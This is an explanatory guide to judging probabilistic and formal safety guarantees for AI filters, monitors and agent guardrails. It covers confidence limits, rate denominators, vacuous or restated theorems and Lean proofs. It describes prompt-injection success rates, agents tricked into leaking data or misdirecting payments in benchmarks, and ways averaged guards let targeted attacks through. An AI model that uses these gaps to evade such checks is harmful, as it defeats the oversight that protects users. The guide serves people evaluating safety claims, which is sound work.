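# How to tell whether a probabilistic guarantee in machine learning safety has content

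## What a probabilistic guarantee says, and three ways it can be empty

A probabilistic guarantee is a theorem that bounds how often a system fails, or how likely it is to fail. In machine learning safety, the system may be a filter that blocks harmful messages, a monitor that watches an AI agent, an image classifier or a robot's controller. Each paper defines what counts as a failure, such as a harmful message that gets through or a collision. The abstract usually gives only the bound, such as "the system fails with probability at most 1%", but the theorem always has the form "if these premises hold, then this bound holds". A premise is anything the proof needs to be true of the system, the data or the world, whether or not the paper calls it an assumption.

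A correct proof shows only that the bound follows from the premises. Coretto (2026) makes this point in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* about Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses as written. Lean does not check whether the hypotheses are true, whether the formal statement matches the claim its author had in mind, or whether the statement was worth proving. Coretto also put five classical results of statistics into Lean and counted the premises. The proofs used 32 conditions with mathematical content, of which the published sources stated 22 and took 9 for granted. The last was a real gap, where the standard proof applies a law of large numbers to a case the law does not cover. Nobody doubted any of the five theorems, and the gap has a known fix. A new theorem about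 a new system probably has at least as many unstated premises, and fewer people have looked for them.

### Is a guarantee just an assumption?

The statistician Andrew Gelman put the point more bluntly in a 2019 blog post, writing that "guarantee" is another word for "assumption". In his view, someone who says that one method has a guarantee and a rival has none is reporting an assumption that the rival's users did not make. Such claims were already familiar in statistics. Wasserman (2008), for example, wrote in *Comment on article by Gelman* that "Frequentist methods have coverage guarantees; Bayesian methods don't."

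In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that a method has "no guarantee" when nobody has found any set of assumptions under which it works, which is worse than having found one. Gelman agreed, and maintained only that a guarantee implies an assumption. Others objected that some algorithms have guarantees that assume nothing about the data. For instance, a clustering algorithm might provably finish within n² steps on any dataset of size n, with an objective value at most 1.5 times the minimum. Gelman accepted this too, but added that guarantees in statistics and machine learning typically concern accuracy and depend on a model.

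Some accuracy guarantees hold without any assumptions about the data. Wasserman (2015) proves one in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics* for a forecaster who predicts each term in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The forecaster takes a weighted average of the forecasts of N algorithms, giving less weight to those with larger past errors. After n steps, the forecaster's average error exceeds that of the best single algorithm by at most √(ln N / (2n)), which is 3.4 percentage points for 10 algorithms and 1,000 steps. The bound holds for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. Foster (1991) had already given finite-sample prediction bounds that hold for all possible data in *Prediction in the Worst Case*.

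So the reply to Gelman is correct, but it helps less with safety claims than one might hope, because the forecaster's bound is relative to the best algorithm. If the best of the ten algorithms has an average error of 50%, the theorem guarantees only that the forecaster's is at most 53.4%. Someone deploying a filter wants to know how many harmful messages will get through next month, which requires generalising from the messages in a test. In an earlier exchange on the same blog, *anti bayesian moment passing* (2018), Gelman listed generalising from sample to population among the key problems of statistics, and said that assumption-free inference cannot do it "except in some very special cases". Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate answers with a stated chance of including the right one, is called "distribution-free", but it still requires the new case to come from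 the same distribution as the old ones, as Jessica Hullman explains in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024).

### The probability terms

Most premises about data use one of three ideas. The first is independence. Two events are independent if one occurring does not change the probability of the other, so the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful messages, and the misses are independent, 0.01% of harmful messages get past both. If the second filter is a copy of the first, 1% get past both.

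Data points are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution. For example, a message has the same 2% chance of being harmful on Friday as on Monday. Papers often assume this together with independence and abbreviate the pair to "i.i.d."

Data points are exchangeable if reordering them, including the new one, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two values, each 0 or 1. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the values are exchangeable. They are not independent, because when the first value is 1, the chance that the second is 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

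By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. If 20 safety checks each fail with probability at most 0.1%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 2%. If the checks were independent and each failed exactly 0.1% of the time, the chance would be 1.98%, so assuming independence barely changes the result. The assumption matters much more for the chance that all the checks fail together, so readers should be most suspicious of it there.

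The failure level, alpha, is the failure rate that a guarantee permits. With alpha = 0.1, the system may be wrong in 10% of cases. The confidence parameter, delta, is the probability of drawing a sample so unlucky that the stated bound is false. With delta = 0.05, if many teams ran the same test on fresh samples, up to one in twenty would report a false bound. A single guarantee can contain both, as in "with 95% confidence, the filter misses at most 1% of harmful messages", where delta is 5% and alpha is 1%. A paper may also divide delta among several bounds. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them is false is then at most the sum of their shares. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), on AI agents that revise themselves and reuse their benchmarks, sets each of two confidence limits at a quarter of the total error it permits, so together they use at most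 half.

Papers use the letters differently. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence intervals with "α = 0.01", where α is a delta in the sense above. A reader who mistook it for a failure level would think the paper had shown a 1% harm rate.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a team tests a filter on 300 harmful messages, picked independently and at random from those it will face, and the filter catches every one. The true miss rate need not be zero. If it were p, the chance of a clean test would be (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p is 1% and 0.2% when p is 2%. A rate of 2% is therefore hard to square with the result, and 1% is about the borderline. The upper confidence limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test falls to delta. Solving (1 − p)^n = delta gives

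p = 1 − delta^(1/n).

At delta = 0.05, the natural logarithm of delta is very close to −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 300 trials, the rule gives 1% and the formula gives 0.99%.

When the test turns up failures, the upper limit is still the p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer equals delta. One failure in 300 raises the limit from 0.99% to about 1.6%. Clopper and Pearson introduced these limits in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934), and they are now called Clopper-Pearson limits. Statisticians call them "exact" because their coverage never falls below the stated level, at any sample size. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*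 (2013), some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. However, exact intervals tend to be wider than approximate ones.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who were reporting zero deaths or complications that the risk could still be as high as 3/n, a formula they recommended for n above 30. The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test with no false alarms on 20 components, for which the exact upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 13.9%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the limits for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. The limit is 0.57% after zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and 0.14% after zero in 2,100. Kaur also calculates that a model which produces harm once in a thousand prompts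 would produce none in a 520-prompt test 59.4% of the time. Getting the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, a figure that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text.

The bound assumes that the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand, since stopping when the results look good calls for a different method. It also assumes that the trials are independent, and *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that documents by the same author, or from related prompts, may not be. Testers can sometimes ensure independence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers testing controllers produced by reinforcement learning, gives each test episode its own independently drawn starting state and noise. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment without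 a further assumption that connects the two. The 95% confidence figure describes how often the method gives a correct limit over repeated tests, not the probability that the filter is good.

### Three ways to be empty

People have long suspected that some theorems in machine learning papers are there for show. In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* criticized "mathiness", mathematics that impresses or obscures where it should clarify. It singled out spurious theorems, which authors add to lend authority to experimental results even when the theorem does not support the paper's main claim. One example was a 2015 paper of Steinhardt's own, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm it proposed. A better-known example was the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks.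 It included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, although the paper was mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but even a correct proof would not have helped much, because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

Authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, must now state on a checklist whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof". *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reproduces this checklist. The requirement addresses missing assumptions and bad proofs, but a theorem can have all its assumptions stated and a correct proof and still be empty in one of three ways.

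It may have a conclusion that excludes nothing. Here is an invented theorem about a content filter:

If at most 0.5% of messages are harmful, then at most 1% of messages are both harmful and missed by the filter.

The theorem remains true even if someone switches the filter off. A bound is vacuous when it excludes nothing or when a useless system also meets it. The most obvious example is an error rate of "at most 140%". Subtler cases come from a badly chosen denominator. Here, the useful figure would be the share of harmful messages that get through. Exact confidence limits can be vacuous too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* notes that when a test finds no harmful outputs, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the harm rate is zero, which every model meets.

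A theorem is also empty when its premises are false or cannot all hold:

> Suppose each message is independent of all earlier ones, and attackers rewrite every blocked message until it passes. Then at most 1% of harmful messages get past the filter.

Rewriting a blocked message makes the new message depend on the old one, which contradicts the independence premise. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof can be valid even though the conclusion is absurd. In a real paper the contradiction would be harder to spot, with independence assumed in the first line of a lemma and the attackers introduced several pages earlier. Deleting the attackers makes the premises consistent, but the independence premise is false for a filter with real opponents. Wasserman's 2015 notes describe the result as a "false sense of security", because practitioners trust a method that a theorist has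 proved to work, and neither side compares the assumptions with the data. Sometimes the data can't show whether an assumption holds. Wasserman calls an assumption fragile if it holds for one distribution and fails for another that no reliable test could tell apart from it.

A theorem's conclusion can still be true when one of its premises is false. The blog post *Assumptions* (2024) explains that the assumptions of a statistical theorem are usually sufficient for its conclusion but seldom necessary. For example, a textbook proof that least-squares estimates are unbiased may assume normally distributed errors, but the estimates are unbiased without that assumption. When a premise is false, the theorem no longer supports the bound, so the bound needs other evidence.

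Then there are theorems whose premises already contain the conclusion:

Suppose two filters each miss a harmful message with probability at most 1%, and their misses are independent. Then the probability that both miss it is at most 0.01%.

The proof is a single multiplication. Such a theorem is a restatement, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises by a trivial step, such as adding or multiplying the assumed failure rates. Strictly, the premises of every valid theorem contain its conclusion, but here the step is so trivial that anyone who accepts the premises has already accepted the 0.01% figure. The theorem also gives no reason to believe the independence assumption, on which nearly all of the improvement from 1% to 0.01% depends. The calculation can still be useful, because it shows which rates someone needs to measure.

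A substantive guarantee rules out outcomes that its premises did not plainly rule out, and its premises can be checked or made true without already knowing the conclusion. The exact binomial bound qualifies, elementary as it is:

Suppose an auditor picks 2,995 of last month's harmful messages, independently and at random, and finds that the filter missed none of them. Then, with 95% confidence, the filter missed fewer than 0.1% of all the harmful messages that month.

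None of the premises involves the overall miss rate, and the auditor can choose messages at random without knowing it. The hard part is getting a complete list of harmful messages to choose from. An auditor who listed only messages the filter had blocked would find no misses, however many there were.

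## Writing the claim out in full

A reviewer can't judge a guarantee without knowing exactly what it bounds, and "99% safe" leaves most of that out. The first step is to rewrite the claim as one sentence that names the failure event, the unit counted (such as a token, an action, a field, a run or a deployment), the population those units come from, the source of the randomness, and the quantities the authors fixed before seeing the data.

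Suppose a hypothetical office agent does 1,000 jobs a day. Each job is a run of 20 actions, and each action fills in three fields, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. If "99% safe" means that at most 1% of fields are harmful, it allows 600 harmful fields a day. If it means 1% of actions, it allows 200 harmful actions, which could fall in 200 different runs and so spoil 20% of the jobs. If it means 1% of runs, it allows 10 bad jobs. It could also mean a 99% chance that the whole deployment goes a year without a failure, a far stronger claim than the others.

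The source of randomness matters just as much, because two models can both be "99% safe" on a randomly chosen task and fail in different ways. Suppose one model fails on 1% of attempts at every task, independently each time. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of making it fail at least once. Suppose the other model always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Retrying the same task doesn't help the attacker, but anyone who finds one of the bad tasks can make the model fail every time.

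Published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, vary in the same way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates against Anthropic's Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Readers could not have calculated the 15-attempt rates from the single-attempt rates. If the attempts on Sol had been independent, each with a 3.1% chance of success, 38% of attackers would have succeeded within 15.

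Changing the population can change the figure even more. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the model's instructions, but on 3.77% of indirect ones, which arrive through web pages, emails or files. Neither rate is the chance of a breach in real use, which also depends on how often and how well people attack. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on one test, but The Decoder reported that it scored 0% on another, which had 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are independent draws from a larger population, the exact 95% upper limit for the second result is still 2.3%.

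### Harmful actions as a share of what?

The denominator of a rate is easy to overlook. *CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) describes a safety layer for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. The threshold comes from conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to choose a setting that keeps the average loss within a limit α.

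The loss for a proposed action is

L = 1 if the action is harmful and its score is at most τ, and 0 otherwise,

and the theorem is that the expected value of L is at most α. This is a joint rate, the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. But Feng and colleagues explain the result differently. With a budget of 0.01, they write, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful" on average. That is a conditional rate, the share of executed actions that are harmful. The two are related by

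conditional rate = joint rate / share of proposals executed.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the phone executes 100 of them. A 1% bound on the joint rate allows 10 harmful executed actions, which is 10% of the actions executed. If the phone executes only 10, all 10 can be harmful.

Feng and colleagues built the calibration set, the labelled data used to choose τ, by logging the actions that fixed agents proposed while working through phone tasks. Their formula divides by all of these actions, including the ones the Guardian would block, so the theorem supports only the joint reading. The two rates would be equal if the calibration set contained only executed actions.

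In their experiments the difference was small. On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% budget, the agent executed 89.95% of actions under the calibrated threshold, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful and executed. So 26 of the 967 executed actions were harmful, or 2.7%. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the share executed will stay that high. The appendix defines both rates correctly, but for GPT-5 on harmful tasks alone it reports a joint rate of 0.40% and a conditional rate of 0.34%. Under those definitions, the conditional rate can't be lower than the joint rate if both cover the same steps. The appendix also defines the "goal achievement rate" as the share of steps executed, so that rate doesn't measure whether the agent achieved anything.

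Here too, the claim should define the failure event carefully. In a separate test that included the Diagnostician, the calibrated threshold gave a harmful executed action rate of 5.67%, above the 5% budget, and the share of actions executed rose to 93.30%. The Diagnostician probably released some actions that the Guardian had blocked. The theorem's loss counts only actions that the Guardian passes, so it would not cover these.

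### When the joint rate is the right one

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives methods for both kinds of rate and advice on choosing between them. The joint rate suits someone with a fixed limit on total harm, such as a hospital that can tolerate a certain number of prediction errors a day. It's the wrong choice for someone who wants only low-risk cases to be acted on, because a system can keep the joint rate low while acting on a few risky cases. A system can even lower the joint rate by acting on fewer cases chosen at random. If 10% of proposals are harmful, a controller that executes a random tenth of them has a joint rate of 1%, even though it can't tell harmful proposals from safe ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly points out that a language model can lower its hallucination rate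 by withholding answers at random, without improving any decision.

Bounding the conditional rate is harder than it looks. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, accept an answer when its uncertainty score is below a threshold, and choose the largest threshold at which, on the calibration set,

accepted errors − α × accepted answers ≤ −1.

With a 10% target, this requires at least 10 accepted answers if none is wrong and at least 20 if one is wrong. Wang and colleagues state that, if the data are exchangeable, an accepted answer is then wrong with probability at most α.

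A simple example contradicts this. Suppose the scores are useless and every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever its score. No threshold can then meet a 10% target, so the rule should accept nothing. But it will accept some answers whenever the ten lowest-scoring calibration answers are all right, which has an 11% chance, and 20% of the answers it accepts will be wrong on average. Bai and Jin note that this conditional rate is difficult to control with finite data and no model of the data. Their own version averages the risk per deployed case over batches and counts a batch with no deployments as zero, which offsets the higher risk in batches with lucky acceptances. A reviewer who wants the plain conditional rate can ask for an older method, which is to fix the threshold, draw a fresh independent sample of executed actions, and compute the exact binomial limit.

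### Averages that hide the dangerous fields

Some units can do far more damage than others. When an agent pays an invoice, text from an email may reasonably affect the wording of a message, but it should not determine which account receives the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) gives each field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. A field fails if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent and the controller let the change through.

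If fields with a given role make up a share p of all fields, and the average failure rate over all fields is at most α, the failure rate for that role can be as high as α/p if all the failures are in that role. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields were targets, so a 1% bound on the average allows about 8% of targets to fail.

To see whether this happens in practice, Rahman and colleagues recorded six language models under prompt injection attacks on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, then replayed the controllers' decisions on the recordings. On InjecAgent, a controller with a 10% budget for the average let only 2.9% of all fields fail, but it allowed every attacked target field through. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the averaged controller let 10.5% of target fields fail, against none for their method. That comparison is a little unfair, since their method had a 1% budget for targets.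 In a closer comparison, they calibrated four single-threshold methods to a 1% target budget. Up to 21.2% of target fields still failed, against at most 0.3% for their method.

Their remedy is to give each role its own budget and threshold. This requires enough examples of each role, because with n calibration fields the smallest budget the method can certify is 1/(n + 1). The 145 to 531 target fields per model were enough for a 1% budget. Each calibration set had only 0 to 22 credential fields, so the authors pooled them with targets and commands. The bound then applies to the pool as a whole, and credentials can still fail more often than the budget allows.

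The defences also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. When the controller rejected every flagged call, the agents completed an estimated 9.9% of tasks, compared with 27.4% under averaged control and 35.1% with no defence. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values where possible raised completion from 9.9% to 25.2%.

Even a rate for one role depends on what its denominator includes. Rahman and colleagues' main rate is calculated over all target fields, including those nobody attacked. Attacks hit 85% to 94% of the target fields in their tests, so including the rest made little difference. But in a deployment where attackers reach only 1% of target fields, a 1% bound would hold even if every attack succeeded. They therefore also describe a version calibrated on attacked fields alone, whose bound does not depend on how common attacks are.

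### Harmful steps and harmful runs

Sometimes a series of actions causes harm even though no single action looks harmful. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note, and later emails the note outside the organization. Labels on individual actions may miss the leak. Even if the labeller labels the email harmful, one harmful action in a run of 20 is a rate of only 5%.

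Yu and colleagues call this a "control-unit mismatch" and prove that a large share of runs can be harmful even when the rate of harmful steps is small. Suppose every run has 100 steps, and 13% of runs end in a leak but have no other harmful steps. At most 1% of the steps in any run are harmful, so the system meets a 1% limit on harmful steps.

They found the same thing in 984 recorded AgentDojo runs from each of two language models. They first used the rate of harmful steps to calibrate a gate that stops a run when an action looks too risky. For Qwen2.5 with a 5% budget, the rate of harmful steps was 2.7%, but 13.3% of runs contained harm, the same share as with no gate. For Qwen3 with a 10% budget, the rate of harmful steps was 4.4%, and 22.5% of runs contained harm, again the same share as with no gate.

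They address this by making the run the unit. The loss is 1 if any event on a declared list of harms occurs before the gate stops the run, and 0 otherwise. With a 5% budget, the average share of harmful runs fell to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3, although for Qwen3 the gate did this by stopping nearly every run. The proof holds only if the authors fix the list of harms, the scoring rule, the rule for choosing what the scorer sees, and the candidate thresholds before calibration.

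Yu and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not bound "harm in every episode or harm outside the ledger", which is their list of harms. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets and future runs, so a particular batch of runs can exceed it. The loss can also be spread very unevenly. If attackers target 5% of runs and succeed every time, the average is 5%, but the people under attack have no protection. The ledger's main test for leaks looks for exact copies of marked private text, so an agent that paraphrases a secret may cause harm outside the ledger, without adding to the loss.

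### A template

Most guarantees fit this sentence:

> At most [alpha] of [units, including those the system blocks or skips, if they count] from [population] have [failure event], either on average over [source of randomness] or with probability at least [1 − delta] over it. This holds if [premises] are true and the authors fixed [quantities] before seeing [data].

If the paper doesn't give enough information to fill in a blank, the reviewer should write "not stated" there and ask the authors. For CORA, the completed sentence is:

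> If the calibration steps and one new step are exchangeable, and the authors fixed the Guardian and alpha before seeing the calibration data, then on average at most a fraction alpha of the actions the agent proposes are both harmful according to the step labels and passed by the Guardian. The average is over the calibration steps and the new step, and the fraction is of all proposed actions, executed or not, on tasks like those in the calibration set.

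## Checking whether the premises already contain the conclusion

A restatement has numbered assumptions and a proof like any other theorem, so it can be hard to recognise on the page. Its authors may not have noticed it themselves. Once a reviewer has written the claim out in full, four steps will expose most restatements:

1. List every premise, including any that the paper doesn't label. Some will be in definitions, in phrases such as "by design", or in the middle of the proof.
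2. Mark where each premise enters the proof, and find the one that carries the hardest step.
3. Delete the description of the paper's method from the premises and see whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. If it does, a rival method would earn the same theorem.
4. For each premise, ask what observation could show it to be false while the conclusion was still in doubt. If only a failure of the system could do so, the premise is the conclusion in other words.

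If two filters each miss 1% of harmful messages, and their misses are independent, then 0.01% of harmful messages get past both. The proof of this theorem is a single multiplication and doesn't depend on how the filters work. To check independence, a team could measure how often the second filter catches messages that the first one missed. Collecting 300 such messages takes about 30,000 harmful messages. If the second filter catches all 300, none of the 30,000 got past both, so the rule of three puts the joint miss rate at no more than 0.01% without the theorem.

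### A guardrail built on a logic solver

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each action of an AI agent before executing it. The guarantee is deterministic, so stated as a probabilistic guarantee it has a failure level of zero.

The agent can act only by filling in a form with fixed fields, such as the amount of a transfer. Ordinary code turns the form into a logical formula. Z3, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then checks the formula together with the current state and human-written safety rules. If the constraints conflict, the system blocks the action. Otherwise, it executes the action.

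The theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the rules, so does every state the agent can reach, no matter how long it runs or how hostile it is. The proof is by induction. Suppose the state satisfies the rules after k steps. If Z3 finds a conflict, the system blocks the next action and the state doesn't change. If Z3 finds none, the system executes the action, and a premise called "structured intent fidelity" guarantees that the real effect matches the formula. Either way, the rules hold after step k + 1.

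The first two steps of the restatement test give this list:

| Premise | Where it enters the proof | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state satisfies the rules | The start of the induction | Run the solver on the starting state |
| Every action goes through the check, and the agent can't alter the rules or the recorded state | Every step | Attack the software that enforces the check |
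| A blocked action leaves the state unchanged | Blocked actions | Look for other causes of change, such as another user spending from the same account |
| An executed action has exactly the effect its formula describes | Executed actions | Run each tool in a sandbox and compare the result with the formula |

The paper doesn't label the premise about blocked actions as an assumption. It appears only inside the proof.

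Most of the difficulty is in the fidelity premise. Under the heading "Assumption 1", Wu and colleagues write that translating open-ended language into formal terms is still an active research problem and that the proof needs the assumption, but they don't state it there. The paper gives two versions elsewhere. In the proof, the assumption means that the executed action does what its formula describes and has no side effects. An earlier section gives a stronger version as a design goal: if executing an action would break a rule, the action's formula contradicts the rules. Equivalently, an action whose formula doesn't contradict the rules breaks no rule, which is what the proof has to establish for executed actions.

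With the stronger version, the theorem restates its premise. Someone could replace Z3 with a language model that judges each action, which is the approach the paper criticises. They could then assume that the model never approves an action that would break a rule, and prove the same theorem by the same induction.

The version in the proof is better because people can test it before any rule has been broken. If a form requests a transfer of $50 and the account falls by $51 because of a fee, the formula is wrong, even if the day's total is far below the limit. Testing gets harder as the fields become more like free text. In a sandbox, people can confirm an amount, but they can't easily confirm that an email labelled "not confidential" contains no secrets. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the list of possible actions short enough for people to audit every translation by hand, and they accept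 that the method is not ready for open-ended tasks.

A failure level of zero also requires the premises to hold every time. If the translation is wrong for one action in 1,000, up to 2% of 20-action runs could contain a wrong translation, by the union bound.

The theorem does add something, because the rules apply to the accumulated state, so checking one step at a time is enough for runs of any length. In one of the paper's tests, an agent has a daily spending limit of 500 and can change the limit only if its privilege level is at least 10. An agent that splits a large payment into small ones will get past a check that considers each payment alone, but this system blocks the payment that would take the day's total above 500. In another test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to send confidential data out of a company network. Once the agent had read the data, the system marked the whole session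 and refused every attempt to switch to the public internet. This rule suits the method well because nobody has to judge whether a particular message contains confidential data.

In the payment test, the solver made no errors with any of the five language models that produced valid actions. A language model used as a judge was right between 43.3% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. But the researchers designed the forms and the rules together, so the test is weak evidence that the fidelity premise holds in a messier setting.

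The rules can also be incomplete. Neither spending rule restricts who receives the money, so an agent tricked into sending a scammer the full 500 breaks no rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that their system proves "the absence of violations against explicitly defined axioms" and not the absence of unsafe behaviour. This claim is much narrower than the paper's title suggests.

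### A checklist that runs before every change

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a similar theorem from premises that are easier to defend. Each agent sees part of the system's state and sends proposed changes to a "meta-agent", which runs an ordinary checklist. The meta-agent computes the state that a change would produce and saves that state only if it satisfies every invariant (a condition that must always hold). The theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, every later state does too.

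Here the conclusion depends on the method. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they cost $105,000. Both could go through without the central check, in which the meta-agent considers one proposal at a time and rejects whichever comes second.

The premises are mostly things a developer can make true by writing the central program correctly. The theorem holds even if almost everything else goes wrong, for example if agents hallucinate or fall for prompt injection, or if the code that computes new states has bugs. The reasoning is very short, since a program that tests every state before saving it will never save one that fails the test. The contribution is the design. Someone could fairly call the theorem a restatement of that design, but the theorem also identifies the central program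 as the one component that has to be correct.

The theorem needs no premise about translation because it concerns only the stored state. Sterling is clear that it does not establish whether the stored state and the invariants match the world. If someone specifies an invariant badly, "the system will enforce it, but misbehave with respect to real-world application". The theorem also does not cover whether outside events are recorded faithfully.

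One of Sterling's applications shows how much this leaves open. Arizona's public health insurance programme pays for up to three detailed drug tests in 90 days if a patient has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, but only one every 7 days if the last positive was within 30 days. David, a hypothetical patient with a long clean record, has a detailed test on March 23. On March 26, a quick screening test detects opioids and the clinic orders another detailed test. The programme won't pay for it, because the positive screen has moved David to the stricter limit. The meta-agent will reject the claim if the screening result is in the system, but will approve it if nobody has entered the result yet. The theorem will still be true if the claim is approved.

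Two of the paper's other results are restatements. One rules out "write skew", a database term for changes that are acceptable separately but break a constraint together, like the two purchases. Sterling defines a write-skew run as any run that reaches a state violating an invariant too broad for a single agent to check. The main theorem already excludes every state that violates any invariant, so this result only names a case the theorem covers.

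The other restatement covers systems where a human supervisor can overrule the checklist, as in both of the paper's applications. The invariants still hold if every change the supervisor makes is a "Safe Counselor Commit", which Sterling defines as a change that preserves all the invariants. So for the supervisor's decisions, the premise is the same as the conclusion. The paper openly acknowledges that supervisors can break the rules.

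A system that blocks every action satisfies both papers' main theorems, so a reviewer also needs evidence that the system allows useful work. Wu and colleagues report that their system blocked no legitimate transfers. Sterling leaves that question to a later paper.

### Why a conditional theorem can be worth having

Cryptographers have relied on conditional theorems for decades. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice.

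Rabin's encryption scheme is a simple example. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes m² mod n, the remainder after dividing m² by n. Suppose an attacker has a method for recovering messages, which means finding square roots mod n. The attacker can use it to factor n. They pick a random number r, run the method on r² mod n, and get back a square root s. Four different numbers normally share this square, and the method's answer doesn't depend on which one the attacker picked. So about half the time, s is neither r nor n − r, and then the greatest common divisor of r − s and n is one of the secret primes.

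With n = 77 and r = 10, for instance, r² mod n is 23. If the method returns 45, whose square also leaves a remainder of 23, the difference between 45 and r is 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a factor of n.

This theorem passes the restatement test easily. Its premise, that nobody can factor such numbers in a reasonable time, doesn't involve messages or encryption. Anyone can try to refute it by factoring large numbers, without studying the encryption scheme, and deriving the conclusion from it takes a real argument. Many other systems depend on the same premise or a closely related one, so every failed attempt to refute it is evidence for all of them. Such a premise can still fail. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that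 protects the internet.

Wu and colleagues compare their approach with public-key cryptography, but their fidelity premise differs from a cryptographic one because each new tool needs its own translation, so success in one deployment is little evidence about the next. Many safety theorems have this weakness. For example, the theorem for SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence, assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. These premises may be true, but somebody has to test each one separately.

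### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean checks whether a proof is correct, which is a separate question from whether the premises already contain the conclusion. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that earlier drafts had errors. At least one inconsistency remains. According to a passage in the appendix, the type-safety theorem rules out programs getting stuck, but the theorem permits getting stuck on an undefined call. Lean would reject any proof that relied on the stronger version.

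Lean can also automate part of the search for premises, because a built-in command lists the axioms behind any proof. An axiom is a statement that a Lean file declares without proof and that later proofs can cite. If the axiom is the theorem itself, the proof takes one line and Lean accepts it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers and found 199 cases of axioms or placeholders standing in for proofs in one of them, ProverBench.

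A theorem's own hypotheses can make it vacuous, and they don't appear in the list of axioms. Engineers face the same problem with model checkers, which are programs that explore every state a model of a system can reach and test whether a property always holds. Suppose the property is "whenever the agent requests a payment over $10,000, a person approves it before the money moves". If the modeller has accidentally left out every payment above $1,000, the property holds only because the model never includes such a request.

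The engineer can detect this by replacing "a person approves it before the money moves" with a statement that is always false and running the checker again. If the property still holds, the model contains no large requests, so the original result was not evidence about approvals.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, apply a similar test to Lean proofs. They replace the goal with an opaque proposition, a name with no content that a proof could use, and check whether the original proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the goal, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The test needs a finished proof, and it can miss vacuous ones. For example, a proof that splits a goal of the form "A and B" and then derives the contradiction in each part will stop compiling when the goal changes.

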